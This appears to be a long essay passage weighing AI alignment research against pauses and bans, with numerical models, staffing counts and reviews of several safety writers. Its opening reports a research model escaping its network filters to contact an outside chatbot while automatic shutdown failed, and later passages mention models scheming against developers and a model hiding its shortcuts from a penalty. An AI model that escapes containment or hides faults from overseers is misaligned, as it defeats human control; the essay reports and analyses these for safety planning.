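OpenAI has paused work several times since the Hugging Face attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run until smaller ones had produced more evidence of alignment. Meanwhile, it expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

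Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that these upgrades were insufficient. On 20 September, a research model meant to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody stopped the run by hand until two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

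OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and would resume only after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing. It would not resume training the model involved, and planned a fresh run with better alignment measures. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company has since built a central control system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and also stops it if the system itself breaks down.

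The incident was a valuable test of OpenAI's automatic shutdown, which failed when little harm resulted, and the company could then replace it. The incident revealed much less about how hard alignment is. Before restarting, OpenAI mainly needed to show that its models could no longer reach the internet, which took 11 days. Showing that a model would behave well with internet access is harder. The largest run had been waiting for evidence of alignment since August, and OpenAI had not given a date for starting it.

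The pause is also weak evidence about whether a longer or wider one would be possible, because OpenAI made the decision alone about its own computers and needed no inspections or agreement from its rivals.

### If the evidence comes too late

Decisive evidence that alignment is hard might come only from a system that nobody can stop. A model that sabotages safety research could also make the evidence more reassuring than it should be. A plan to pause once the danger is clear may therefore never lead to a pause, even if the mechanisms for pausing work.

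Suppose there is a 30% chance that a three-year pause is needed, in which case it would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. An unneeded pause would lower that chance by 1 point, which is within the range of roughly 0.3 to 2 points implied by the background risks in Section 4. If decisive evidence always came in time, pausing only when necessary would add 3 points on average.

If the evidence has only a 50% chance of arriving in time, whichever world we are in, waiting for proof of danger before pausing would add 1.5 points, while pausing unless there is proof of safety would add about 2.7. Under the second rule, we would always pause when a pause was needed, and unnecessary pauses would subtract only 0.35 points on average. It remains the better rule as long as an unnecessary pause subtracts less than about 4.3 points, though a pause could subtract more than that if it let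 a less careful rival take the lead.

OpenAI moved towards this rule during its autumn pause. The company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI says it is still working towards that.

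## When is it better to back only one strategy?

The case for a split depends on the first units of effort on a strategy doing the most good. Sometimes they do no good, because the strategy works only if enough people back it.

### When half an effort achieves nothing

Suppose a campaign for restraint needs 70 units of effort to succeed, alignment needs 60, and the budget is 100. An even split gives each 50 units, and both fail. Since the two together need 130, the best anyone can do is pick one and give it enough to succeed. How the remaining 30 or 40 units are used makes no difference, because they are too few for the other to succeed.

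Slight uncertainty about the thresholds doesn't change this. If alignment could need anything from 55 to 65 units and restraint anything from 65 to 75, 50 units on either still achieve nothing. A split starts to look good only when nobody can rule out success with little effort. Under Section 2's log-uniform belief, with difficulty anywhere between 1 and 1,000 units, 50 units have a 57% chance of being enough and 100 units have a 67% chance, so half the effort provides most of the benefit.

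An international treaty is probably the closest real case to a sharp threshold. Carlsmith assumes that a coalition including neither the US nor China would not be enough. A treaty that governments can secretly break may also be worth very little. His example is the ban on biological weapons, which had no effective verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for years while the ban was in force. Half the diplomatic effort that a treaty needs could therefore bring much less than half the benefit.

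Most other forms of restraint can be adopted in small steps. Companies can agree in advance on when to hold a model back, and funders can move money from scaling up models to understanding them. Journals can record who made a discovery without publishing the details, much as physicists did in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Each of these might gain a little time without a treaty. AI Impacts describes a bad habit among people who worry about AI of treating any pressure above zero as overwhelming. They count a temporary pause as no pause, and a regulation that would miss some dangerous projects as worthless.

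AI Impacts also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution, including nuclear power, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. Countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement not to. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because none of those fields had a handful of companies planning to spend more than $700 billion in a year.

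A campaign for a single law has its own threshold, because the law either passes or it doesn't. California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but the governor vetoed it. The effort was not entirely wasted, since Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, later co-sponsored SB 53, which became law. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* (2025), a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens takes the near miss as a sign that a win isn't far away. His brief look at past regulation suggested that weak rules lead to strong ones more often than not, though he also found cases where they didn't. If so, the gains from campaigning build up over time, as they do in research. But he also considers the state laws passed so far much too weak to prevent extinction, so a series of small wins could still fall short of what is needed to prevent it.

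Alignment research is similarly mixed. A method for controlling a superintelligent system might protect nobody until researchers finish it. But Carlsmith expects safety to come in stages, with a new standard to meet at each level of capability. Making the next generation of AI systems safe would then be useful even if nobody knew how to handle the generation after it, particularly if the safe systems could help with alignment research.

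How a donor should respond to other people's spending also depends on how sharp the thresholds are. With diminishing returns, the strategy others have neglected is more attractive, all else equal, but if one strategy is close to a known threshold, completing it is more attractive. Suppose alignment needs 60 units of funding and has 55, while restraint needs 70 and has 20. A donor with five units can solve alignment, but would achieve nothing by giving to restraint.

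### A small donor in a large field

If nobody knows where the thresholds are, it is better to choose by how neglected each strategy is. Suppose the best split for the whole field is 70% alignment and 30% slowing AI, and existing effort is 190 units on alignment and 10 on slowing AI. If alignment effort stayed the same, the field would need about 71 more units for slowing AI to reach that split. A donor with 1 unit to give, or 50, should therefore put all of it into slowing AI, despite believing that alignment deserves most of the money.

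This advice goes wrong if many people follow it without checking what the others are doing. Ten donors with 20 units each might all see the same gap and fill it. Alignment would then have 190 units and restraint 210, which is more than half of the money when restraint should have had 30%. A donor's choice of side would also make no difference if a large funder were already steering the field towards 70:30, because the funder would respond to a gift to restraint by moving some of its own money to alignment.

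The bigger difficulty is finding out how effort is split now. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* still has the most detailed count of people, listing 620 at active technical organisations and 489 at non-technical ones. The non-technical group is mixed, and includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Only nine of the 45 non-technical organisations are categorised as "advocacy", and they employ 79 people in total. The three that most clearly campaign for a halt are Pause AI, ControlAI and MIRI, with 35 people between them.

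The table treats all 620 technical staff as working on alignment and shows what a newcomer should do if the best split is 70:30.

| Who counts as working on restraint | People | Alignment's share now | Where the next people should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three groups campaigning for a halt | 35 | 95% | The next 231 to restraint |
| All advocacy groups | 79 | 89% | The next 187 to restraint |
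| All non-technical staff | 489 | 56% | The next 521 to alignment |

Two people who agree about the best split and accept the same count can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about whether governance researchers are working on restraint. The technical total is also a loose measure of alignment work, because it includes 100 people at organisations that mainly test models for dangerous behaviour, and such testing helps both strategies.

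The count misses a lot of people. It lists 15 people doing technical safety at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, while another count found about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, roughly 200 of them at OpenAI. It also leaves out academics who work on safety without calling it that, as one of them pointed out. It may be too high elsewhere, since someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there do relevant work. Most of these corrections would raise alignment's share. But the figures date from September 2025, before the public attention and company pauses of 2026, and the restraint side may have grown a good deal since.

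Spending figures are less complete. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave nearly $40 million to MATS, which trains safety researchers, and $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. That year, the largest AI safety group that American law allows to lobby without limit spent $310,000 on lobbying the federal government, while the AI industry spent more than $100 million. However, direct lobbying is only part of advocacy, and the gap between research and policy grants is easy to exaggerate. One tally of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants listed only three for policy work out of 158, but it omitted several worth more than $1 million each.

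A single gift can also change how much funding a strategy has. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group, about 65 times that lobbying figure. The group works on child safety and worker protection as well as AI risks, so it is hard to say how much of the money will go to slowing AI.

### Is restraint the neglected side?

Dickens argues that policy work is much more neglected than technical research, and that within policy, advocacy is more neglected than research. According to Rethink Priorities' summary of his review, funding for work that turns proposals into law is less than 10% of funding for all research. He also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, of three governance researchers for every advocate. AI companies fund technical safety work themselves, but he thinks most of their policy spending goes to opposing safety rules. Several large grantmakers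 are already looking for overlooked technical ideas, so a newcomer is less likely to find one.

He also favours advocacy because he gives a 25–75% chance of transformative AI within five years, and most safety research works best over two decades or more. Ideally people would study AI policy for 10–20 years, reach a consensus and then campaign for it, but by then it would probably be too late.

He thinks research and policy are each unlikely to prevent extinction. He is more hopeful about policy because he is fairly confident that alignment is nowhere near solved, while it is less clear what it would take to pass good regulations. In effect, he favours the strategy whose difficulty is less certain, since it might turn out to be easy. That is a reasonable argument for trying policy, but it would be much less convincing if a few years of serious campaigning achieved little.

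Dickens cautions that he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into each side, that he has no background in policy, and that he spent an hour on some topics that deserved a dissertation. The staffing figures allow a rough check. If returns are logarithmic, the next person adds value in proportion to a strategy's importance divided by the number of people already working on it. With 79 people in advocacy, the next person should join them unless alignment is more than about eight times as important. That threshold rises to about 18 times if only 35 people work in advocacy, and falls to about 1.3 times if all 489 non-technical staff count.

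His argument therefore depends on leaving governance researchers out of the count. He excludes them because policy research is an earlier step in the same process. Somebody still has to write the bill and persuade legislators to vote for it, and very few people do either. If the steps depend on each other, a surplus of researchers makes advocates more valuable. But if governance researchers spend part of their time briefing officials, as some surely do, the shortage of advocates is smaller than it looks.

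In a later essay, *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (2026), Dickens says that research on AI capabilities gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment. This is evidence that alignment is underfunded too, but it doesn't help a donor choose between alignment and restraint, because both get far less investment than capabilities.

In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he explains that he wants his donations to increase the chance of a global ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe. He does not expect the plan to work. He puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, thinks survival will mostly come down to luck, and calls pause advocacy the "least-bad plan", though he admits he has no strong argument for that ranking. His position is easier to defend as one donor's decision than as advice for the field. If he is right about how few people campaign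 for a pause, his donation might be well placed even if he is wrong about the prospects for alignment.

### Specialists in a mixed field

People are harder to divide between strategies than money is, and two people can get more done on both strategies if each works on only one. Suppose one person could produce 10 units of alignment research a year or 4 units of work on slowing AI, and another could produce 2 units of research or 6 of work on slowing AI. If both split their time equally, together they produce 6 units of research and 5 of work on slowing AI. If each does only what they are better at, they produce 10 and 6.

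If the field later needs more restraint, the people who should move are those who give up the least alignment work for each unit of restraint they add. Often they won't be alignment researchers. Dickens cites a 2009 study of American lobbying in which most factors did not predict success. One of the best predictors was how many of an organisation's lobbyists had worked in government, so he suggests that safety groups hire former officials and their staff. Policy jobs may also require a law degree, a particular citizenship, or living in Washington or Brussels.

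Training is much better developed on the research side. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, while probably hundreds will finish fellowships in governance and policy. But restraint may be short of paid positions rather than people. One British lobbyist with five or six years' experience, who wanted to move into AI safety, reported seeing only one or two suitable openings in the previous six to twelve months. If that is typical, a donor could do more for restraint by funding another job than a machine learning researcher could by applying for it.

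Donors have something like specialised skills too, because the law treats some donors differently from others. In the US, gifts to charities are tax-deductible, but charities can do only limited lobbying and can't take part in elections. Other non-profit groups can lobby freely, but gifts to them aren't deductible and most private foundations avoid them. Individual donors are therefore among the few who can readily fund these groups.

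Donors who fund lobbying groups can't deduct those gifts from their taxes. For someone with an income of $5 million, a $1 million gift to a charity costs about $659,000 after the deduction, the same as a $659,000 gift to a lobbying group. Lobbying would therefore have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. It could easily do so if advocacy is as neglected as it appears from the narrower counts. Donors don't always have to give up the deduction to support advocacy, since MIRI and PauseAI US are both charities that campaign for a halt.

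### If only a ban would save us

All of this assumes that both strategies have some chance of working. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that trying to solve alignment currently has none. According to Carlsmith, they believe humans at their current level of intelligence should stop trying to align superintelligent AI, so they favour the "pause and enhance" strategy from Section 4.

They think alignment is solvable in principle, but only by people so much more intelligent than today's geniuses that they never wrongly believe a plan will work. Their complaint is about researchers' judgment rather than a shortage of time or money. If today's researchers can't tell a sound plan from one that only looks sound, hiring more of them produces more plans but no better way of choosing among them. After a mistaken plan for superintelligence, there might be no chance to try another.

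The halt Yudkowsky and Soares want would need an enormous effort, and they cite the Second World War as a precedent. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. MIRI's immediate aim, as quoted by Dickens, is a more modest "off switch", meaning the systems and infrastructure that would let governments shut down frontier AI projects or ban them generally.

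Carlsmith agrees that restraint deserves serious effort, and finds the comparison with the war a useful reminder of what people can do. But he thinks betting everything on an international ban would be a mistake. He sees a variety of realistic scenarios in which technical work improves humanity's chances, some with substantial restraint and some without. In one, AI systems do much of the alignment research during a slowdown of a few years. In another, there is no slowdown, but alignment turns out to be manageable.

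He also doubts, for the reasons in Section 4, that a ban could last for decades. If it collapsed after five years, a world that had abandoned alignment research would be no better prepared than before. Even the plan to enhance humans might only postpone alignment research, because the enhanced researchers would probably have to study real AI systems eventually. Someone would then have to decide which experiments were safe and when development could resume.

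The two sides disagree about whether humanity can survive without a ban lasting decades. Carlsmith accepts that focusing on the ban would make more sense for someone highly confident that it can't, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident.

In a rough model, let b be the chance that only a decades-long ban can save us. If that isn't the case, we have a 60% chance of surviving without a ban, and alignment research can raise it. A ban would save us either way. Campaigning for one could therefore help whenever we would otherwise die, while research could help only if we can survive without a ban.

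When b is 95%, the next dollar should go to campaigning unless research could raise its chance of success by at least 19 times as many percentage points as campaigning could raise the chance of a ban. The threshold is 1.4 times as many when b is 50% and slightly more than half as many when b is 10%. So two people who agree about how hard it is to get a ban could still disagree completely about where the money should go if they use different values of b.

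Justifying a high value of b requires believing both that alignment is very hard and that a shorter or partial pause would fail even with good technical work. Yudkowsky and Soares have reasons for believing the second claim, but the tests described in Section 5 can't confirm it because they involve systems much weaker than the ones at issue. Yudkowsky's view may be less absolute than it sounds. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported research into how neural networks work internally.

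### Is restraint too unlikely to bother with?

Other people would concentrate on solving alignment instead, because they expect little restraint whatever campaigners do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gives a careful version of this view in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He describes five situations, each with less political will than the one before, and a sensible plan for each.

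| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | Take about ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability |
| B | The US government | Secure a lead of one to three years for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spend a lead of two to nine months on safety, then hand over quickly to AI systems |
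| D | A small team inside a company | Use limited computing power to reduce the risk and prepare a handover that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a great deal.

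Events since then have not clearly outdated his ranking. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 show that companies will sometimes delay their work for safety. But those pauses lasted, or were due to last, only weeks or a couple of months, which is closer to Plan C than to Plan A. His advice would also have people prepare for problems like managing a short company pause well.

His estimates can equally support working on politics. If political will makes the difference between a 7% risk and a 75% risk, increasing it is extremely valuable. Suppose there is a 40% chance of ending up with Plan D, and some research would reduce the risk under that plan by one percentage point. That research would reduce the overall risk by 0.4 points. A political campaign with the same budget would do as well if it raised the chance of Plan A by 0.6 points at the expense of Plan E. If Plan A instead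 replaced a less dangerous situation with a 40% risk, the campaign would have to raise the chance of Plan A by 1.2 points.

This comparison depends on how much the next unit of effort would raise the chance of success and how much that success would be worth, not on whether Plan A starts with a 1% or a 20% chance. Carlsmith similarly separates the claim that a strategy is unlikely to work from the claim that something else would help more. A donor needs the second claim to choose between strategies.

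Preparing for the most likely situation is compatible with trying to bring about a better one. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of how AI might develop, have since published a hopeful proposal, also called Plan A. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* names Greenblatt as one of these forecasters.

People may also judge alignment work and efforts to slow AI by different standards. AI Impacts observes that researchers respond to a huge technical problem with enthusiasm for a huge effort, but treat the difficulty of coordination as a reason to give up. Slowing AI is not obviously harder than ensuring that a machine capable of taking over the world is acceptably safe before anyone else builds a dangerous one.

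Still, a low chance of success is some evidence that more effort won't help much. One way to account for this is to assume that the odds of success rise in proportion to the number of people working on a strategy. If alignment has 620 people and a 50% chance of success, ten more people raise that chance to 50.4%. If restraint has 35 campaigners and a 1% chance, ten more raise it to about 1.3%, a smaller gain. If restraint starts with a 2% chance, ten more add nearly 0.6 percentage points, a larger gain than they would bring to alignment.

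Assuming success on either side is equally valuable, the ten newcomers should join the campaign for restraint if it has more than about a 1.4% chance of working. This threshold is low because ten people are a big addition to the 35 already there. Counting all 79 people in advocacy groups as working on restraint raises the threshold to about 3%, and counting all 489 non-technical staff raises it to about 27%. Someone who gives restraint a 10% chance should therefore send the newcomers to restraint under the first two counts and to alignment under the third.

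## Can work on one strategy undermine the other?

The argument for doing both assumes that effort on either strategy is at worst wasted. If work on one strategy does more harm than good, diversification doesn't justify giving it even a small share of the effort. Critics have made this charge against both strategies. Some say that alignment research can remove the reasons for slowing down, and others say that slowing down can hold back alignment research.

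### Problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the computer engineer Wei Dai divides safety problems by whether the people who decide about deployment recognize and understand them. Company leaders and policymakers understand a *legible* problem, so they are unlikely to deploy a system, or let others deploy it, while the problem remains unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well go ahead without a solution. Dai notes that real problems lie on a spectrum between the two.

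Dai thinks the problems legible to most companies include a model that says it wants humanity to go extinct and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, because people who can't see a problem tend to reject it as an example. His list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, starts with philosophical problems such as decision theory and metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true). An AI that reasoned badly about ethics might pass every test of its behaviour and still give terrible advice to a society that relied on it.

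If leaders delay deployment only until the problems they can see are solved, solving those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems they can't see. Dai concludes that working on highly legible problems, the ones that leaders can easily see, may do more harm than good, much like making AI more capable. But making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because it gives leaders a reason to wait.

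A research project can also go from helpful to harmful. Once leaders understand a problem they had overlooked, solving it removes a reason to wait, even though other problems are still hidden. Dai advises organisations to change direction when this happens. He developed the argument while trying to understand why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field.

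### When does alignment work do net harm?

Suppose a new system would have a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe if a company deployed it now. Researchers can reduce this risk to 25% by solving a legible problem. But that problem is one of the main reasons leaders might pause, and a pause would give researchers time to reduce the risk to 10%. For simplicity, assume that solving the problem now would not change the risk after a pause.

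If there is a 40% chance of a pause without the research, the overall risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%.

If the research changes the chance of a pause to q, the overall risk becomes

q × 10% + (1 − q) × 25%.

This is 19% if the research leaves the chance of a pause at 40%, and 22% if it lowers that chance to 20%. So the research does net harm only if it lowers the chance of a pause below 20%.

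| Chance of a pause without the research | Overall risk without the research | The research does net harm if that chance falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | Never |
| 40% | 22% | 20% |
| 60% | 18% | 47% |
| 80% | 14% | 73% |

If the chance of a pause starts below 25%, the research reduces the overall risk even if it makes a pause impossible, because a pause was unlikely anyway. When a pause is likely, it usually matters more than the research, so a small drop in its chance is enough for the research to do net harm. At a starting chance of 80%, a drop of 7 percentage points is enough.

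The size of the improvement matters too. If the research cut the risk from deployment from 30% to 15%, it would be worth doing even if it eliminated a 40% chance of a pause. In the original example, if the research also reduced the risk remaining after a pause from 10% to 8%, the threshold would fall from 20% to about 18%.

### Do leaders hold back at all?

In many of the replies to Dai, commenters questioned whether leaders would wait even for legible problems. One called this the "halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if it had a clearly demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophe. If they are right, the chance of a pause is already low, so alignment research can't reduce it much.

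Dai answered that his argument could be restated for whichever problems hold up deployment. That makes the argument more accurate but narrower. A third commenter gave the example of the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. A worse document would make the models worse, but the company would be very unlikely to delay a release because of it, so improving it would not bring deployment forward.

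OpenAI's autumn pause, described in Section 5, supports Dai to some extent. The model's escape was a highly legible problem, and fixing it was enough for training to resume, although harder questions about the model's behaviour remained open. But the pause lasted only 11 days, so fixing the problem quickly lost little research time. The company also kept holding back its largest training run because it lacked evidence of alignment, which is a less legible problem than containment.

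In a later discussion, another participant described playing a portfolio of desperate strategies in the hope that one would work. Dai replied that he used to support this approach but now thinks it is unsafe, or at least that the portfolio has to be restricted a lot. He would keep three kinds of work:

- pausing AI, along with other measures that help with both legible and illegible problems, such as improving how well society reasons
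- making illegible problems more legible
- working directly on illegible problems.

So Dai still favours a split, but one that leaves out much of today's alignment research. He values a pause partly because he worries about more than AI taking control. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says that at least one of the other risks probably can't be made acceptably low without a long pause, perhaps lasting decades. For example, knowing how to treat AI systems well may depend on understanding consciousness. In the earlier numerical example, someone would do the research without worrying about its effect on a pause only if the chance of a pause was below 25%. That threshold falls to 18% for someone who thinks a long pause would reduce the risk to 2% instead of 10%.

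One participant in the later discussion doubted that the argument would rule out much. The participant noted that companies had released several "woke" versions of Grok and many models that users could trick into helping with terrorism, though those models were not yet clever enough to help much. The participant added that most people who want a portfolio are worried about problems that companies would not wait to solve before releasing a model, such as models scheming against their developers.

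Dai agreed that gathering evidence of scheming seems clearly good. But he thought solving scheming might be harmful, because the unsolved problem could later become legible enough to stop deployment. He said he wouldn't want to work on solving it himself, but was not sure enough to talk others out of it. The other participant thought preventing scheming was "pretty clearly great", because a pause to solve it seemed unlikely, and making widely used models stop scheming would be worth much more than a temporary pause.

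The calculation above supports that reply if a pause is unlikely or the solution would remove a lot of risk. It supports Dai if a pause is likely and solving scheming would leave most of the danger. Evidence of scheming could make a pause more likely without solving anything. If it raised the chance of a pause from 40% to 50%, the overall risk would fall from 22% to 20%. Research on the legible problem would reduce the risk to 19% if it had no effect on the chance of a pause, but only to 20.5% if it lowered that chance by 10 points.

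### Research that helps with hidden problems, or makes them worse

Solving illegible problems may require solving some legible ones. In Dai's summary, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that learning to align current models builds knowledge and skills for aligning systems too capable for people to supervise directly. Dai disputes how much aligning the more capable systems depends on aligning current ones, and how promising the existing methods for aligning the more capable systems are. He also asks whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

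Timing also makes legible problems more attractive. The commenter who mentioned Anthropic's document thought the best time for safety research is probably just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can produce the relevant failures in experiments. This will make the problems both more legible and easier to solve. Another commenter noted that failed research on a legible problem can support caution. If attackers keep defeating every defence against misuse, for example, regulators have more reason to hold models back.

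John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to work on legible problems for a different reason. He thinks it often makes the illegible problems worse, and he doesn't worry much that it will give people false confidence. His main example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The model might learn to give answers that look good to the raters, which would make its remaining faults harder to see. Google's accident in Section 5 involved a different method, but it shows how training can do this. A penalty made a model stop mentioning its shortcuts, but the model kept taking them.

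Wentworth's objection is that a technique can hide problems, which makes the deployed system riskier whatever the chance of a pause. By contrast, if alignment research is harmful only because leaders react badly to it, it does no damage when a pause was never likely. Wentworth's problem can be addressed without moving money from alignment to restraint, either by choosing other techniques or by measuring whether a technique has removed a fault or only concealed it.

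### Alignment research that speeds up AI

RLHF also illustrates a second worry, that alignment research makes AI more capable and so shortens the time before someone builds a dangerous system. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) credits RLHF with turning ungovernable language models into helpful assistants. This change made the models safer to use but also much easier to sell.

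Commenters on Dai's post disagreed about how serious this is. One thought that alignment findings always make AI more capable once they are widely known. Another thought that fear of advancing capabilities had kept researchers from trying concrete ideas, and that this had slowed progress on illegible problems more than it had slowed AI. A third guessed that advances in harmful capabilities had outweighed the missed opportunities, but admitted that the question would be hard to study without bias.

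By Section 3's formula, an average researcher in a field of 600 people with ten years to go adds about as much alignment progress as a three-day delay would. If that researcher's discoveries bring the dangerous system forward by more than about three days over their whole career, they reduce the total amount of alignment progress.

Even three days is probably more than the average researcher's effect. If all 600 brought the system forward by that much, and the effects added up, it would arrive five years earlier. That is hard to believe when, by Dickens' estimate, capabilities research gets about 100 times as much money as alignment. The harm more likely comes from a few discoveries that companies can use to make better products, and the companies would soon have made some of those themselves. Spillovers are therefore more a reason to be careful about what to study and publish than to stop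 funding alignment.

Belrose, by contrast, argues that if most advances in alignment also improve capabilities, the two may be almost inseparable, and stopping capabilities work could stop progress on alignment too.

### Would a pause hold back alignment research?

Belrose contributed to an online debate about pausing AI in September 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest public model. She argued that researchers improve a complex system by testing it and fixing the faults they find, and that a pause would limit them to models they could "already align pretty well". Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the field had nothing like a general intelligence to study. In her view, the theories it produced then did little good and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She expected something similar during a pause.

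Some commenters replied that the failure of those theories was no evidence that newer methods would work. They also doubted that RLHF had given GPT-4 good goals, because it might only have taught the model to play a nicer character.

Events since 2023 partly support both sides. More capable models have failed in ways that researchers could hardly have studied in GPT-4, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. That supports Belrose's view that researchers learn from stronger systems, but it also suggests that they could learn little about later systems from GPT-4's good behaviour. Her argument is also weaker against a pause today than it was in 2023, because researchers would have much stronger models to study during one, with many known faults that nobody has fixed. As more capable models appear, her argument becomes one about when to pause.

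Belrose's second objection is that when a pause ends, AI could improve so suddenly that researchers would have little time to find faults, or to use each model to help align a slightly stronger one. If governments stop the training of stronger models but not the development of better chips, developers could use the accumulated hardware all at once after the pause to train much stronger models, an effect known as *hardware overhang*. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

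PauseAI supports a pause, but its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes Belrose's calculation and calls it a serious concern. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht says there is little or no overhang at present, because new methods have always been at the edge of what existing chips could handle. Leicht gives this as a reason to be wary of dramatic action, since a long pause could create an overhang.

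At Belrose's rate, chips would improve by only 7% during a three-month pause and about 2.3-fold during a three-year one. Better algorithms could matter much more. Epoch AI's best guess, cited in Section 4, is that they cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance tenfold a year. If that continued for three years, the combined gains would let developers do about 2,300 times as much with the same money. That figure is probably too high, because a pause would also slow algorithmic progress, for the reasons in Section 4.

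An overhang means that after a pause, AI catches up to where it would have been without one. The catch-up squeezes development into a shorter period, which may be the most valuable one for research. Suppose researchers learn as much from a final year of studying nearly dangerous systems as from four ordinary years. A two-year pause today would add two ordinary years of research, but if the rush afterwards cut that final year to six months, it would cancel the gain. This is another reason for a pause to come late.

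Governments could also lift a pause gradually, though Belrose doubted that they would manage this well. The process would also take years. Suppose that after a three-year pause, governments allowed the effective computing power of new models to rise tenfold every six months. If chips and algorithms were still improving at the rates above, developers would need nearly four more years to use up the overhang, so the restrictions would need political support for almost seven years in total.

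Another participant in the 2023 debate accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, since the serious proposals were not for a brief pause followed by a return to normal. This participant wanted governments to first monitor computing power and enforce existing laws, then build an international system that would allow only AI developers had shown to be safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that the debate's organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month pause that an open letter had called for earlier that year. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap does not ensure a lasting agreement will follow. If none does, the world still gets the overhang, and countries outside the pause will have had time to catch up.

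### Power, rivals and backlash

Restraint could also do harm unrelated to alignment research. Carlsmith worries that it could concentrate power, cede ground to authoritarian states and provoke a backlash.

Power could become concentrated if governments allowed only a few licensed developers to build advanced AI, or if enforcement needed a very powerful international body. Belrose thinks a global pause would probably need something like a world government. In the discussion of the essay, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if such a pause worked, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at 1–2%.

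With those figures, a global pause is obviously a bad idea, and it would still be one if the risk from misaligned AI were much higher. Suppose a pause cut that risk from 30% to 10%, and permanent tyranny were as bad as losing control to AI. The pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of it creating a tyranny were below about 22%. Her critic in the debate replied that countries have mostly contained the spread of nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections, without creating a global dictatorship. So the form of enforcement can matter as much as how dangerous AI is. If inspecting chips and data centres would be enough, the chance of tyranny is probably far below 22%, but it would be harder to be confident of that if a pause also required surveillance of researchers everywhere.

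A pause that includes only democracies could give authoritarian states time to take the lead. Suppose a careful developer's system would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if launched now and 10% if launched after a pause, while a rival's system would carry a 40% risk. Considering only the risk of catastrophe, the pause does more harm than good if it gives the rival more than a two-in-three chance of launching first. But people may also care about who is in control if AI goes well. Someone who thinks an authoritarian state's success would be half as bad as a catastrophe should reject the pause if the rival's chance of launching first is more than one in three. This is a strong reason to prefer a pause that includes the main rivals, or one short enough to use up only part of a lead.

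A backlash against an early pause could make later restraint harder. If a government pauses AI early and nothing visibly goes wrong, many people will conclude that the danger was exaggerated, even if the pause prevented the harm. Suppose an early pause removes 2 points of risk, while a later one would remove 20. If the early pause reduces the chance of the later one from 40% to 20%, that adds 4 points of expected risk, for a net increase of 2. If it instead leaves behind working inspections and raises that chance to 50%, expected risk falls by another 2 points. Early work on restraint is therefore safer when it goes into monitoring and the legal power to stop development, which would still be useful if the first pause proved unpopular.

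## How should an AI company divide its computing power?

For an AI company, restraint means moving chips from capability research to safety research or to customers. Gan's model of pauses, introduced in Section 3, quantifies this choice and tests whether a government could limit both the danger and the delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same model to examine whether the chips for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability researchers.

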